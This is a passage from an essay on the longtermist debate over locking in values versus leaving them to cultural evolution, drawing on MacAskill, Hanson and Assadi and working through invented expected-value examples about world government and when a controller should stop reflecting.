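Nearly everyone in this debate sees some danger in both stability and change. In passages that Hanson quotes from *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He argues that if people leave everything to cultural evolution, the ideologies that bring the most military power and try to eliminate their competitors will suppress the rest. Assadi thinks it plausible that an evolutionary future would be an existential catastrophe, permanently destroying most of humanity's potential, because there is no reason to expect the fittest values to be the best.

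The opposite danger is that stability would preserve mistakes, and if value is fragile, even a small mistake could lose most of the future's value. MacAskill takes this danger seriously too. He thinks people who become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and he wants as much moral progress as possible before any lock-in. Assadi warns that steps towards a world government increase the risk of a global tyranny, and suggests that cooperation between separate powers may be a safer way to control competition.

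*Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the trade-off with a strong world government that would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. The future's expected value is 0.99 of its full value without this government and 0.95 with it, so people should refuse. They should accept only if the government removed a risk of more than 5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a permanent loss of quality can outweigh a modest gain in safety.

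A similar calculation applies to a controller deciding whether to freeze its values now or keep reflecting. Suppose acting on its present values would achieve half of what is possible by its own ideal standards, and another century of reflection would raise this to 60 per cent. Waiting is worthwhile if the risk of losing everything to a usurper or a corrupted argument during that century is below about 17 per cent. A controller secure enough to meet this threshold should therefore wait, while a less secure one may have to fix some of its values before it has finished examining them. Improving its security early would reduce the need to do so.

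*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests several ways to delay lock-in, such as laws that expire unless renewed and a temporary ban on settling space. MacAskill's book goes further and proposes a "long reflection", in which a safe and stable world spends centuries debating what a good society would be. Hanson doubts that deliberation has changed values much in the past. He also argues that any central power strong enough to protect the debate and limit competition could itself cause the lock-in MacAskill fears. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power.

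This is a strong objection to creating a central power for the sake of reflection. It is much weaker once a controller exists, because the power Hanson fears is already there, and a ban on further reflection would not make it less dangerous.
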